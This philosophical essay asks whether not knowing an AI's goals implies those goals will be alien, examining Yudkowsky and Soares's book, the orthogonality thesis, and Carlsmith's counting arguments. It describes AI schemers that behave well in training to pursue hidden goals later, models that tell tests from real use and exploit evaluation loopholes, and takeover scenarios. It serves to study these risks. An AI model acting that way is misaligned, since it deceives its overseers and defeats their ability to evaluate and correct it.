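# Does not knowing an AI's goals mean they will be alien?

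## The steps from unknown goals to alien goals

Researchers in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems might do harm and how people might prevent it, have long disputed what such systems will pursue if nobody can choose or check their goals. A goal here is whatever outcome or kind of action a system's behaviour reliably centres on, though researchers dispute whether it is also a distinct thing inside the system. An alien goal is one that no human holds and that people would not readily understand as worth pursuing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are the best-known writers to forecast that future systems will have alien goals, most recently in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One common argument for that forecast is that developers do not know what goals their systems have, so those goals are probably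 alien. This argument needs another premise, because not knowing a system's goals does not by itself show that they are likely to be alien.

### How a language model gets its dispositions

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Such a model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that the patterns the model comes to rely on emerge from those adjustments. In ordinary software, by contrast, engineers write out instructions for the task.

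In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, a large part of them text that people wrote, and predicts what comes next. After a wrong guess, the algorithm computes how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight slightly. Weeks or months of this, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, produce a "base model" that has learned a great deal nobody programmed into it. The UT Austin lecture slides *How models are made* give an example of such learning. In a model's numerical representation of words, starting at "sushi", subtracting "Japan" and adding "Germany" leads to a point near "bratwurst".

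Pretraining produces a base model, which further training turns into an assistant. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares how two versions of one small model respond to a message from a person who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version just continues the text, as pretraining taught it to. The other version has been through post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples and then on rewards, either for answers that human raters prefer or for answers that pass a check, such as a correct solution in mathematics. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), which proposes building values into the training text from the first token onward, describes current practice as the reverse, with developers first training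 a raw model that nobody has explicitly aligned with human values and aligning it afterward.

No one writes a goal into the model at any point in this process. Users give AI agents goals in plain words, and companies open each conversation with hidden instructions, but these are inputs. Whether the model follows their letter, their spirit or neither depends on weights that no person set. Rewards don't specify a goal either. When a rater approves an answer, the algorithm strengthens whatever made that answer more likely, which might include a wish to help, a wish to please and a habit of sounding confident. People sometimes summarize this by saying that AI systems are "grown, not made". Sean Trott uses the slogan with reservations in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, because researchers know a lot about these models, including the prediction task, the mechanism that updates the weights and,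 for open models, the training data.

### Specifying, verifying, predicting

"We do not know its goals" can mean several things. It may mean that developers cannot specify the goal they want precisely enough for training to aim at what they meant. A school board that wants educated children but pays teachers by exam results will get good results, but not necessarily educated children. Developers who train AI on human ratings have a similar problem, because what raters approve of only roughly matches what the developers had in mind.

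Not knowing an AI's goals may also mean that developers cannot verify which goals it ended up with. Suppose a firm audits a new bookkeeper every week of her trial period, and the books always balance. She may be honest, or she may be an embezzler who knows about the audits and is waiting for them to end. Language models have begun to raise this problem in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. Testers could misjudge goals in the same way, since they mostly infer those from behaviour too.

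The last kind of ignorance can remain even when the other two are gone. You may know that a friend cares about honesty and still not know whether she would tell a dying man a comforting lie. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that produces the same honest conduct throughout training and testing, without pretence, but departs from honesty in some other cases. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them in training. Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, means the example to be partly reassuring. Two honest people would also disagree over sufficiently bizarre cases, and we do not conclude that one of them will cheat us.

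Progress on one of these three problems would not bring progress on the others. A developer who could state the intended goal perfectly might still be unable to tell whether training had instilled it, and a developer who could read a system's goal from its weights might find one she never wanted. All three problems are limits on what developers can state, check or foresee, so they don't show whether a system's goals are alien or familiar.

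### What "alien" can mean

The word "alien" is ambiguous too. In the sense defined above, it describes a goal's content. People also call a goal alien when they cannot trace it to anything in the data, rewards or procedure that produced it, and sometimes just because it is bad for humans.

An alien goal need not be harmful or hard to explain, and a human goal can be either. A system that had learned from human writing to humiliate its rivals would have a cruel but human goal. A system that wanted every answer to contain an even number of words would have a goal no human holds, but it would bother almost nobody. Researchers might trace that preference to raters in the training data who happened to favour such answers, yet be unable to explain why a model had an ordinary human taste, such as a fondness for one minor poet.

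Authors also differ on which goals count as human-like. Carlsmith calls motivations "human-like" if they are built out of human concepts, so a machine bent on filling the universe with paperclips counts as human-like as long as it means by "paperclip" what we mean. On the definition used here, its goal is alien, since nobody holds it or would see the point of it. A reader who misses this difference may think Carlsmith disagrees with someone whose view he shares.

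### The missing premise

With the terms fixed, the inference looks like this:

1. Developers cannot specify the goal they want a system to have, cannot verify which goal it has, and cannot predict how that goal will extend to new situations.
2. So, for all they know, the system may have any of a great many goals, human-like and alien.
3. *Under the correct measure over those goals, the human-like ones have little weight.*
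4. So the system's goal is probably alien.

A measure is a rule that assigns a weight to each region of a space of possibilities. The step from 1 to 2 is reasonable. The step from 2 to 4 fails without 3, which is in italics because people who go straight from not knowing an AI's goals to concluding that they will be alien have left it out.

Let *G* be the set of goals a trained system might have, *A* the alien ones among them, and μ a probability measure on *G*. The probability that the system's goal is alien is then μ(*A*). Our ignorance of the goal means that *G* is large, but it does not determine μ(*A*). Suppose *G* contains a thousand goals, of which ten are human-like. If every goal has equal weight, the probability of an alien goal is 0.99. If training favours human-like goals, so that each has five hundred times the weight of an alien one, the alien goals have 990 parts in 5,990,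 and the probability falls to about 0.17. In both cases, an observer knows equally little about which goal the system has.

When a stranger sits down opposite you on a train, you have not chosen her goals, you cannot check them, and you could not say what she would do in a shipwreck. It would still be odd to conclude that she probably wants something no human has ever wanted, because you know a good deal about where strangers on trains come from. With a creature from another planet, you would be much less confident that its goals were familiar, because you would lack the background knowledge you used to judge which goals were likely.

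An AI's goals can differ from what its developers intended without being alien. Premise 1 does give some reason to expect a difference, since developers who cannot steer training with any precision have probably missed the goal they were aiming for. That inference is reasonable, though it too relies on a measure, one that gives the intended goal little weight. But the goals developers might produce by accident include flattery, self-promotion and a wish to look busy, which are all common among people. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a discussion of the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book from the book's online supplement, summarises the fourth chapter as the claim that AI preferences will be "weird, and at least slightly different from what any human intended or asked for". This combines two claims. The claim that the preferences will be slightly different is far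 easier to believe, and it gives very little support to the claim that they will be weird.

### Why orthogonality does not fill the gap

The principle most often brought in at this point is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that an agent at any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. His examples include a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means, and such skill can serve any end.

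The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky's own account of the idea, says that at least one possible agent exists for a given goal, and leaves open what human researchers will want to build or manage to build. The weak form of the thesis is that some possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient and faces no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. Kind AIs are possible as well. The account also allows that particular designs may suit some goals and not others. For example, designers can only formulate AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, to care about direct functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal.

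Neither form of the orthogonality thesis assigns a probability to any goal. The thesis would still be true if every AI ever built turned out gentle and helpful. Similarly, people of any height can have any surname, but we can't infer from this how likely a tall person is to be called Smith.

The orthogonality thesis is mainly useful against the optimistic idea that a clever enough machine would see for itself that counting sand is pointless and take up something better. If the thesis holds, intelligence alone will not correct a badly chosen goal. But this only leaves alien goals possible, as premise 2 already did. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates of AI safety slide from the possibility of unfriendly AI to its being likely, and that misleading language in the founding papers encourages this. A footnote to *Orthogonality is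 expensive* similarly observes that people who argue that doom is likely generally mean that a typical human-made AI will not have recognisably human values, which is a stronger claim than orthogonality.

Bostrom thought that even if the thesis is true, we could still predict what a superintelligent system will want or do, and he lists three ways. The first is to rely on its designers' competence to give it the goal they chose. The second is to rely on inheritance from a human template, as with a simulated human brain. The third is to work out the intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, that would serve almost any final goal. Premise 1 rules out the first. Inheritance is more interesting, because a model trained on human writing falls between a copied brain and a mind made from nothing, and Bostrom's paper has no category for it. He adds in passing that an AI with a simple goal like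 sand-counting would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This begins to supply a measure, but it dates from 2012 and compares how hard the two would be to create rather than what happens when a network learns from human text.

### Where the inference sits in the larger argument

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in four steps. First, AIs built with anything like current techniques will end up with a complex tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training. Second, the world such AIs most want is basically valueless by human standards. Third, superintelligent AIs of this kind will be able to take over the world and get what they want. Fourth, if we build them, they will do so. Carlsmith numbers all four as premises, although the fourth begins with "So"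 and is really the conclusion.

The inference from ignorance to alienness is one way to argue for the first step only, and the other steps need their own support. The book also treats them separately, covering strange preferences in chapter 4 and the danger of those preferences in chapter 5. *Resources for Chapter 4* lists what AIs will want and what is so bad about their wanting strange things as different questions.

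Carlsmith shows that the rest of the argument stays the same if "strange, alien drives" is replaced with "motivations that aren't exactly right". This is because it relies on an older idea, the fragility of value, which holds that extreme optimisation for even slightly wrong values ends in a worthless world. Yudkowsky and Soares nearly grant this. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they allow that some drives loosely related to human concepts might survive in a superintelligence, but answer that most ways of getting something we care about into an AI's preferences still end badly for us. So refuting the alien-goals forecast would not by itself refute their pessimism.

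Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI motivations will be alien but denies that this implies disaster. He points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make when someone alters a picture to fool them, so they must recognise cats in some unhuman way, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses. An AI with alien motives will behave oddly on some inputs, but anyone predicting catastrophe must also show that the odd behaviour will occur on the inputs that matter and will take the form of seizing power. Carlsmith still calls the prospect of alien motivations extremely scary.

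People have taken four positions on how probable alien goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that human goals are a tiny fraction of the goals a mind could have, and that current training gives no good reason to expect a system to end up with them. Critics of counting arguments object that the number of possible alien goals is not evidence about which goal training will produce, even when combined with the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Others argue that pretraining on human text makes human-like goals much more likely. The fourth position is that nobody yet has a defensible way to assign these probabilities, and that the honest course is to make no forecast.

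## The case that unknown goals will be strange

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for thinking human-like goals are unlikely, though it has changed a good deal since Yudkowsky first published the idea behind it.

### A map of possible minds

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky said that people who asked him what artificial intelligences would be like were asking a trick question. He argued that "human" names a natural class because all humans share one brain architecture, whereas "artificial intelligence" is about as informative as a word for everything that is not a duck. He asked readers to picture a sphere containing every possible mind, with all of humanity in one tiny dot. Around the dot is a region of minds smarter than ours that we would still recognise as people, and around that is a larger region of whatever such people might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds stranger minds. Two AI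 designs, he wrote, might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, since those two at least share some molecular machinery. Phil Goetz, commenting on the essay, agreed that the space is very large but rejected the petunia comparison, because sharing parts does not make two things alike. He pointed out that *Hamlet* is nothing like a menu, even though every English document contains the word "the".

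Yudkowsky also estimated the size of the space of possible minds, counting only those that can be fully described in a trillion bits, about 125 gigabytes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion, a number some 300 billion digits long. Most of these may describe no mind at all, but presumably an enormous number do. A claim that all minds do something then has that many chances to be false, since one counterexample disproves it, and a claim that some mind does something has as many chances to be true. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle any particular claim. For instance, no mind with a finite memory can store an unlimited list, however many minds there are.

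Yudkowsky concluded that people should resist generalising over the whole space of possible minds. He was warning those who imagined themselves in the machine's place and concluded that any mind would do as they would. But the warning applies equally to pessimists, because "all AIs will have alien goals" is a generalisation of the same kind and has just as many chances to be false. The range of possible minds also doesn't show how likely each kind is, since developers do not pick one at random. Predicting what a particular AI will want requires some knowledge of how it was made. Yudkowsky more or less said this in 2008, when he asked people to discuss the causal consequences of a mind's particular makeup.

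### Hard calls and easy calls

By the time of the 2025 book, the argument was about training. According to the *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025), training on answers that people approve of strengthens whatever produced them, which need not be a wish to help. It might be a drive that humans have no name for, which happens to yield helpful text whenever a rater is reading, and the difference may show only when the system has options it lacked in training. A system that wanted people to express happiness might then discover that drugging them works best. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many outcomes to be odder than that. They illustrate the point with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy.

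In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting which drives an AI system will end up with is a "hard call", but predicting that they will not be the ones humans wanted is an "easy call". Steven Adler explains in his review of the book that hard calls concern chaotic details, which a small change in the world could alter, while easy calls concern endpoints that a system reaches whatever path it takes.

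The book's introduction, which Lincoln Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, uses a lottery ticket to argue that we can predict an AI will not want what we want even if nobody can tell what it will want. Nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, yet it is safe to predict that you will lose. In a draw of six numbers from 49, there are 13,983,816 possible results, and only one matches your ticket.

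She does, however, know that the lottery machine gives every ball the same chance, and ignorance alone would not have given her those probabilities. She also knows that the numbers on the ticket have no influence on the balls. If she didn't know this, it would be harder to predict that the ticket will lose. Suppose the ticket's holder has tampered with the machine so that his combination is a million times likelier than any other. His chance of winning is now about one in fifteen. He will probably still lose, but if he made his combination another hundred times likelier, he would probably win.

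Developers choose an AI's training text, examples and rewards with an intended goal in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that this influence is small compared with the number of ways to miss that goal. They cannot show this with the lottery comparison, because it starts from a draw that nobody influences.

The book's other easy calls also depend on knowing something. An ice cube will melt in hot water although nobody can track its molecules, and both physics and long experience with drinks support the prediction. Stockfish, a chess program, will beat you with moves you cannot foresee, but we know exactly what it is trying to do. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines. Quirk, who agrees that nobody should build them, complains that the physics analogy suggests the confidence of a natural law. He also finds a gap at the step where the AI grows smarter and invents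 new options for itself. Its drives are supposed to diverge from its training at that point, but he does not think Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that it will be so creative. They accept that easy calls can fail. One of their examples is Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972 when the easy call was that she would die.

Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed a dozen examples. The one closest to a forecast about goals is that a superintelligence will not dutifully serve the people who created it, which leaves open whether its goals will be strange. Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller argument for strange goals in the online supplement, starting from curiosity.

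### Why a useful drive need not be a human one

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* for people who think a superintelligence would surely share our feelings. Some argue that a sufficiently smart mind would be conscious and would therefore feel for others. Others expect it to love novelty, because a mind that never tries anything new cannot learn, or to be fair, because cheaters get a bad reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity as their test case and ask whether a smart AI that lacked it would have reason to acquire it. A "convergent" trait is one that minds with very different starting points would all acquire.

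They grant that any mind that wants to steer events has to find things out, and that one that never investigated anything unfamiliar might die because of something it hadn't learned. That is probably why animals evolved curiosity. But human curiosity has several parts. Besides the impulse to investigate something odd, we enjoy the search, feel satisfied by the answer and approve of ourselves for wanting it. We even like a raccoon more when we see it trying to open a sealed container in the rubbish. Each of these needs its own machinery in the brain, and a mind could do the useful part, investigating, without most of it.

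So the optimist has offered a false choice between delight in discovery and no interest in discovery. An AI could instead work out what a piece of information is worth. Decision theorists define the value of information as the improvement it brings in the result one can expect:

VOI = E[max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, answer)] − max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*)

Here *a* stands for an available action and *U* for how well things turn out. The first term is the average result if the agent learns the answer before it acts, and the second is the best it can expect if it does not. Suppose one discoloured patch of ground in fifty hides treasure worth 100, and digging costs 10. Digging blind loses 8 on average, so an uninformed agent does not dig and gets nothing. If a probe could reveal the treasure, the agent would dig only where there was treasure and would gain 90 one time in fifty, an average of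 1.8. It should therefore use the probe whenever that costs less than 1.8, even if it has no curiosity about what is underground.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without human curiosity could still seek information whose benefit nobody could have estimated in advance, which is where someone might think curiosity is most useful. They say our sense of which oddities deserve a look is itself a set of estimates, which evolution tuned. A strange squawk from the bathroom grips us and a discoloured patch of ground interests us a little, but nobody is intrigued to find in the morning that their hands are still attached to their wrists. A different kind of mind could study the cases where idle exploration proved useful, form the general idea of information that is valuable for non-obvious reasons, and set aside time to look for more of it. It might do this better than we do, since people were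 content for a very long time to explain lightning by an angry Thor, and the correct explanation bores many students.

The usefulness of investigation therefore explains why a capable AI would investigate, but it gives no special reason to expect the AI to be curious in the way humans are. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely investigate through plain calculation, because that is efficient and because minds with many different starting points could end up there. For AIs that have only just become able to investigate what they do not understand, they expect some third method, neither human curiosity nor calculation. They allow that a model might come to value exploration for its own sake, for instance if training rewarded random exploration early on. They find it significantly easier to predict that AIs will not care about curiosity in its human form.

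To make alternatives to the human mind easier to imagine, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind that runs on prediction and planning alone. It has 200 wants, none of them humanlike. For example, it cares about a kind of symmetry that differs from ours. It also likes code that uses memory elegantly, because gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, built in that taste when it served a goal the mind has since outgrown. The mind combines all its wants into one score and takes whichever action it expects to score best. When the result is disappointing, it revises its predictions without feeling pain. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this mind as a second example to set beside the human one, not as a prediction of the first superintelligence, which they expect to differ from both.

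To consider whether anyone could talk such a mind into becoming happy, they simplify it further, to a machine that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. The machine can foresee that once it switched to pursuing happiness, it would never want to switch back. But it can also foresee that its happy successor would spend resources on happiness and make fewer cubes. It cares about cubes now, so it declines. Most of us would likewise refuse a pill that would make us care about titanium cubes above all else, and the fact that we would later beg to stay that way would be no reason to take it.

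An AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would see little appeal in a pill that made it curious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pill to a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. You open car doors to get to the shops, and the drug might leave you sitting in the driveway, opening and closing the door.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that a mind doesn't need boredom to avoid getting stuck. It can divide its time between trying new options and exploiting the best one found so far, a problem that statisticians and computer scientists have studied in detail. A superintelligence that wanted only to eat tasty cheesecake might use up a galaxy over its first million years trying every plausible kind, then turn all the remaining galaxies into the best one. It would know that a human would find this dull, but it would have no reason to care. They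 think the same reasoning covers friendship, honour and most other parts of human psychology. They allow that an AI might have its own distant counterpart of a sense of humour, but it would make no sense to us.

This argument relies on a claim about where human drives came from, not just on our ignorance of an AI's goals. On this account, pain probably began as a reflex that jerked a limb away from damage. Evolution later added a central signal that discouraged repeating the harmful action, and later still connected that signal to prediction, so that we now dread a thing before it happens. Our feelings are products of that particular history, and a system with a different history will probably have other mechanisms that serve the same functions. This is a reason to give human-like goals little weight, and someone who knew a great deal about AI could still hold it.

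The argument is strongest against its stated target, people who think human feelings are inevitable in any intelligent mind. But "not inevitable" is a much weaker claim than "improbable". To support the stronger claim, Yudkowsky and Soares add that there are an enormous number of ways for a mind to be effective and that the odds of an AI following the human path are very low. This argument from the number of possibilities needs its own defence.

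If a mind that wants titanium cubes has reason to go on wanting them, then a mind that starts out with something like human curiosity has the same reason to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such an AI might well replace the feeling with a more efficient calculation, but in a footnote they limit this to AIs that do not prefer the emotional way of doing it. They similarly conclude only that AIs without "some seed of care" for such things would not grow to care about them. So a great deal depends on whether training produces that initial care, and most of today's models learn from text in which people are often curious.

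### Caring at least a little

Suppose that training does give an AI some concern for humans, but only a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want", an idea that occurs in the training data. If that preference received only a billionth of the universe's resources, people could presumably live very well, since a billionth of our own galaxy is a hundred stars or more.

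They doubt this hope at every step. They guess that acquiring preferences from whatever one hears about is probably a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. An AI that did it indiscriminately would care about Hell roughly as much as it cared about Heaven. If an AI did acquire the preference, they mostly would not expect the preference to survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself. And if it survived, the AI's other preferences would distort it. People who want to preserve nature would still, given the power, do something about the larvae that eat other animals alive. In the same way, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them.

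An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might interpret that goal strangely. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for the end of humanity. It might keep people apart for their own safety and let all but the most cautious ruin themselves with badly chosen wishes. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. For much the same reason, they reject the idea that an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent good. They point out that even an AI with every human value except a preference for novelty might repeat the same "best" day for ever.

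Yudkowsky and Soares think that, in principle, designers might one day avoid having to write down every human value with its exact weight by building an AI that aims at whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. But they consider today's training methods too coarse and indirect to produce such an AI.

Several of the bad outcomes on their list are not alien. Plenty of people would like to lock in the morals of one decade permanently, and folk tales are full of wishes granted too literally. This part of the case therefore supports the fragility of value more than the forecast of alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI's other preferences would distort its kind one, but how much they would distort it depends on how strange they are, which is the point in dispute.

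### Does the argument prove too much?

The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarizes the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as follows. Knowing that natural selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. Most of what it might want is easier to get if we are dead. Joy and value are rare among minds, so the future it creates will probably contain little of either.

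Hanson objects that these steps apply to our descendants as well as to machines, since our descendants will also change under selection and training. If we divide future beings into a small "us" and a big "them", we cannot predict what they will want, and they will be much stronger than us. By the same reasoning, they will kill us, and we must prevent them from ever existing. An argument that leads to this conclusion about every changed descendant must have a flaw. Hanson takes the comparison seriously because he thinks of AIs as our descendants. According to Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, he believes humanity's greatest risk is losing its ability to evolve culturally rather than an AI takeover.

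Some people told Hanson that AIs might change faster than other descendants. He answers that culture also changes values quickly, and he is not sure why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures live through. Others said that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes us quite pliable. He suggests three places where the argument might go wrong. Joy may be common among minds. An AI's past training may let us predict, to some extent, what it will want later. And people may keep influencing AIs for a long time, by reacting to what they do and rewarding some of it, instead of losing all influence early.

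In a reply beneath the review, a commenter whom Hanson treats as one of the book's authors argues that most ways of banging iron together do not make a good engine, but it does not follow that any change to an engine's design will break it. The commenter says random changes will ruin the engine, but people who understand engines and want this one to run can change the blueprint safely. Hanson responds that the book does not discuss such knowledgeable changes, and asks whether they are more feasible for other descendants than for AIs.

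The curiosity argument suggests a better answer than the engine does. It applies to minds that start without any basis for human feeling, which children have from the start. Children become curious whether or not their grandparents know how curiosity works, because it comes with the brain. Culture then shapes these shared traits in different ways, and we have long experience of how far the differences tend to go. AI developers can't rely on an inheritance of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore worry about AIs without condemning every human descendant, so long as their argument rests on the different origins of AIs and humans and not merely on the difficulty of prediction.

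This answer also commits Yudkowsky and Soares to the claim that a model trained on human writing inherits far less from us than a child does. And it exempts our descendants from the worry only while they keep brains like ours. Hanson could ask about people ten thousand years from now who have redesigned their own brains, and Yudkowsky and Soares might have to agree that the same worry applies to those people.

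In another exchange under the review, a reader objected that the book claims only that the details are unpredictable. By this reading, someone who knew what our ancestors needed to eat could not have predicted that we would like ice cream rather than, say, raw bear fat with honey and salt. Hanson replied that if we could predict the broad features of an AI's values, we could make AIs with broad features we like. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that broad features are not enough, because an AI that cares about people in roughly the right way might still grant ruinous wishes or build a paradise for nematodes. That would answer Hanson's point about control, but they would also be conceding that training might reliably produce goals of a familiar general kind.

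## Counting possible goals, and the objection that counting proves nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from numbers when they say that a mind can be effective in an enormous number of ways, few of them human. Joe Carlsmith makes the most careful argument of this kind in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which addresses the more specific worry that an advanced AI might behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. He calls such an AI a schemer. On his full definition, a schemer understands the process that is training it, and it aims for high reward because it expects this to bring it or other AIs power later.

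### Carlsmith's two arguments

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during training. Several kinds of model would do well. One has the goal its developers intended, which is to collect the coins. Another's goal is something that came with the coins throughout training, such as round gold objects, and another's is the reward itself. These goals have to be fairly specific, or the model would not end up with the coins. A schemer collects coins now so that it can pursue its real goal later. That goal can be almost anything, provided it is large-scale and long-term enough to make power useful. For example, it might be to create paperclips, staples or happiness until the end of time.

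From this Carlsmith builds what he calls the strict counting argument:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with any of a very wide range of goals.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

He presents this argument without endorsing it, because he does not see what justifies the last step. That step would be justified if training picked at random among all the models that earn high reward, but training may favour one class of models over another. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and you don't know which food Bob likes, the ratio is a poor guide to where he ate last night.

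Carlsmith is moved by the "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training will not select one. He admits that this isn't especially principled. The number of possible schemers matters here only as a reason to take scheming seriously. An AI might also behave well because it wants the staff who built it to get a pay rise, but he would not give that idea much weight merely because nobody had refuted it. Weighing all the considerations, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for an AI that is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its situation and comes out of standard training.

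The same argument applies to alien goals as to schemers. Human-like goals are specific and few, while alien goals are endlessly varied, so most possible goals are alien, and an AI's goal is therefore probably alien. Carlsmith notes that the same pattern underlies the common worry that good goals are a narrow target. Counting fills the gap in the argument from ignorance by giving every possible goal the same weight.

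The two conclusions do differ. The scheming argument explains how a goal unrelated to the training task could survive training, which is that the AI hides it. An AI that openly wanted staples would pursue them instead of coins, and training would correct it. So someone who doubts that AIs will scheme should exclude most alien goals from the count, keeping only those that happen to produce rewarded behaviour. A schemer's goal also doesn't have to be alien, since Carlsmith's own list includes happiness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same situation without counting: multiple goals fit the training rewards, and the training method's inductive biases, its tendencies to settle on some solutions rather than others, determine which of them carry over to new situations.

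Carlsmith thinks counts usually mislead because people forget how strong the selection is. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories build working cars all day. Suppose there were 2 to the power of 100 schemer-like goals for every goal of any other kind. If each small adjustment in training can rule out half the remaining goals, 100 adjustments are enough to cancel that ratio, and as he understands it, a large training run may make more than a million. He invented the ratio, and the calculation only helps if training does push against schemers, but it shows that we can conclude very little from a huge ratio alone.

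### The principle of indifference

The strict argument needs a rule that turns a count into a probability. The usual one is the principle of indifference. If the possibilities H₁, …, Hₙ exclude one another and cover every case, and the evidence E gives no reason to favour any of them, then

P(Hᵢ | E) = 1/n.

Under the principle of indifference, if *m* of the *n* possible goals are alien, the probability of an alien goal is *m*/*n*. For a quantity that can take any value between *a* and *b*, the principle spreads probability evenly, so an interval of length *s* gets probability *s*/(*b* − *a*).

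The idea has a long and partly successful history, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen tells in *Indifference*, a chapter of his book *Laws and Symmetry*. Leibniz stated it in 1678 and thought metaphysics could prove it. In the eighteenth century Buffon applied it to a needle dropped on a floor with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If every position and angle is equally likely, the needle will cross a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32, and people who have tried dropping the needle got results very close to that.

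The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 how the principle breaks down. Suppose you draw a circle of radius 1 and an equilateral triangle inside it, with its corners on the circle. You then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

You might choose the two ends of the chord at random. The triangle's corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. If you turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord, the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

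You might instead choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, anywhere from 0 to 1. The sides of the triangle lie at a distance of 1/2, and chords get longer towards the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if it lies closer than 1/2. The probability of that is 1/2.

Or you might choose the chord's midpoint at random from the disc. The midpoint has to fall within 1/2 of the centre, in a smaller disc with a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

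Each method spreads probability evenly over its possibilities, and nothing in the question favours one method over the others. Choosing a distance and choosing a midpoint can even be described with the same variable, the distance *d* from the centre, but the first spreads probability evenly over *d* and the second over *d*². If a machine drew the chords, the question would have an answer, and you would find it by looking at how the machine worked.

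Van Fraassen uses a plainer case. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 centimetre. Spreading probability evenly over edge length gives 1/2. For the same cubes, spreading it evenly over face area, which can be up to 4 square centimetres, gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volume, which can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives 1/8. He concludes that neither indifference nor any other purely logical ground can fix a unique probability.

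### The same trouble with goals

Goals cause the same difficulty. Suppose the developers of a model that answers a company's customers have somehow narrowed its goal down to a few candidates. It may want customers' problems solved, or it may want customers to approve of it, and many people want such things. Or it may be a schemer that wants the world to contain as many printed copies as possible of one letter of the alphabet, which no human wants. The developers know nothing that favours any of these possibilities, so they decide to treat them as equally likely.

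| How they list the possibilities | What gets an equal share | Share of human-like goals |
|---|---|---|
| By what the goal is about | customers; letters | 1/2, or 50% |
| By type of goal | solving problems; winning approval; multiplying a letter | 2/3, or 67% |
| By exact goal | solving problems; winning approval; each of 26 letters | 2/28, or 7% |

All three lists are sensible, and the developers could move the human-like share further. If they list fondness for each pair of letters instead of each single letter, there are 325 letter goals, and the share falls to 0.6 per cent. If they go back to single letters and split the wish to solve problems into a thousand goals, one for each kind of customer, the share rises to 97 per cent.

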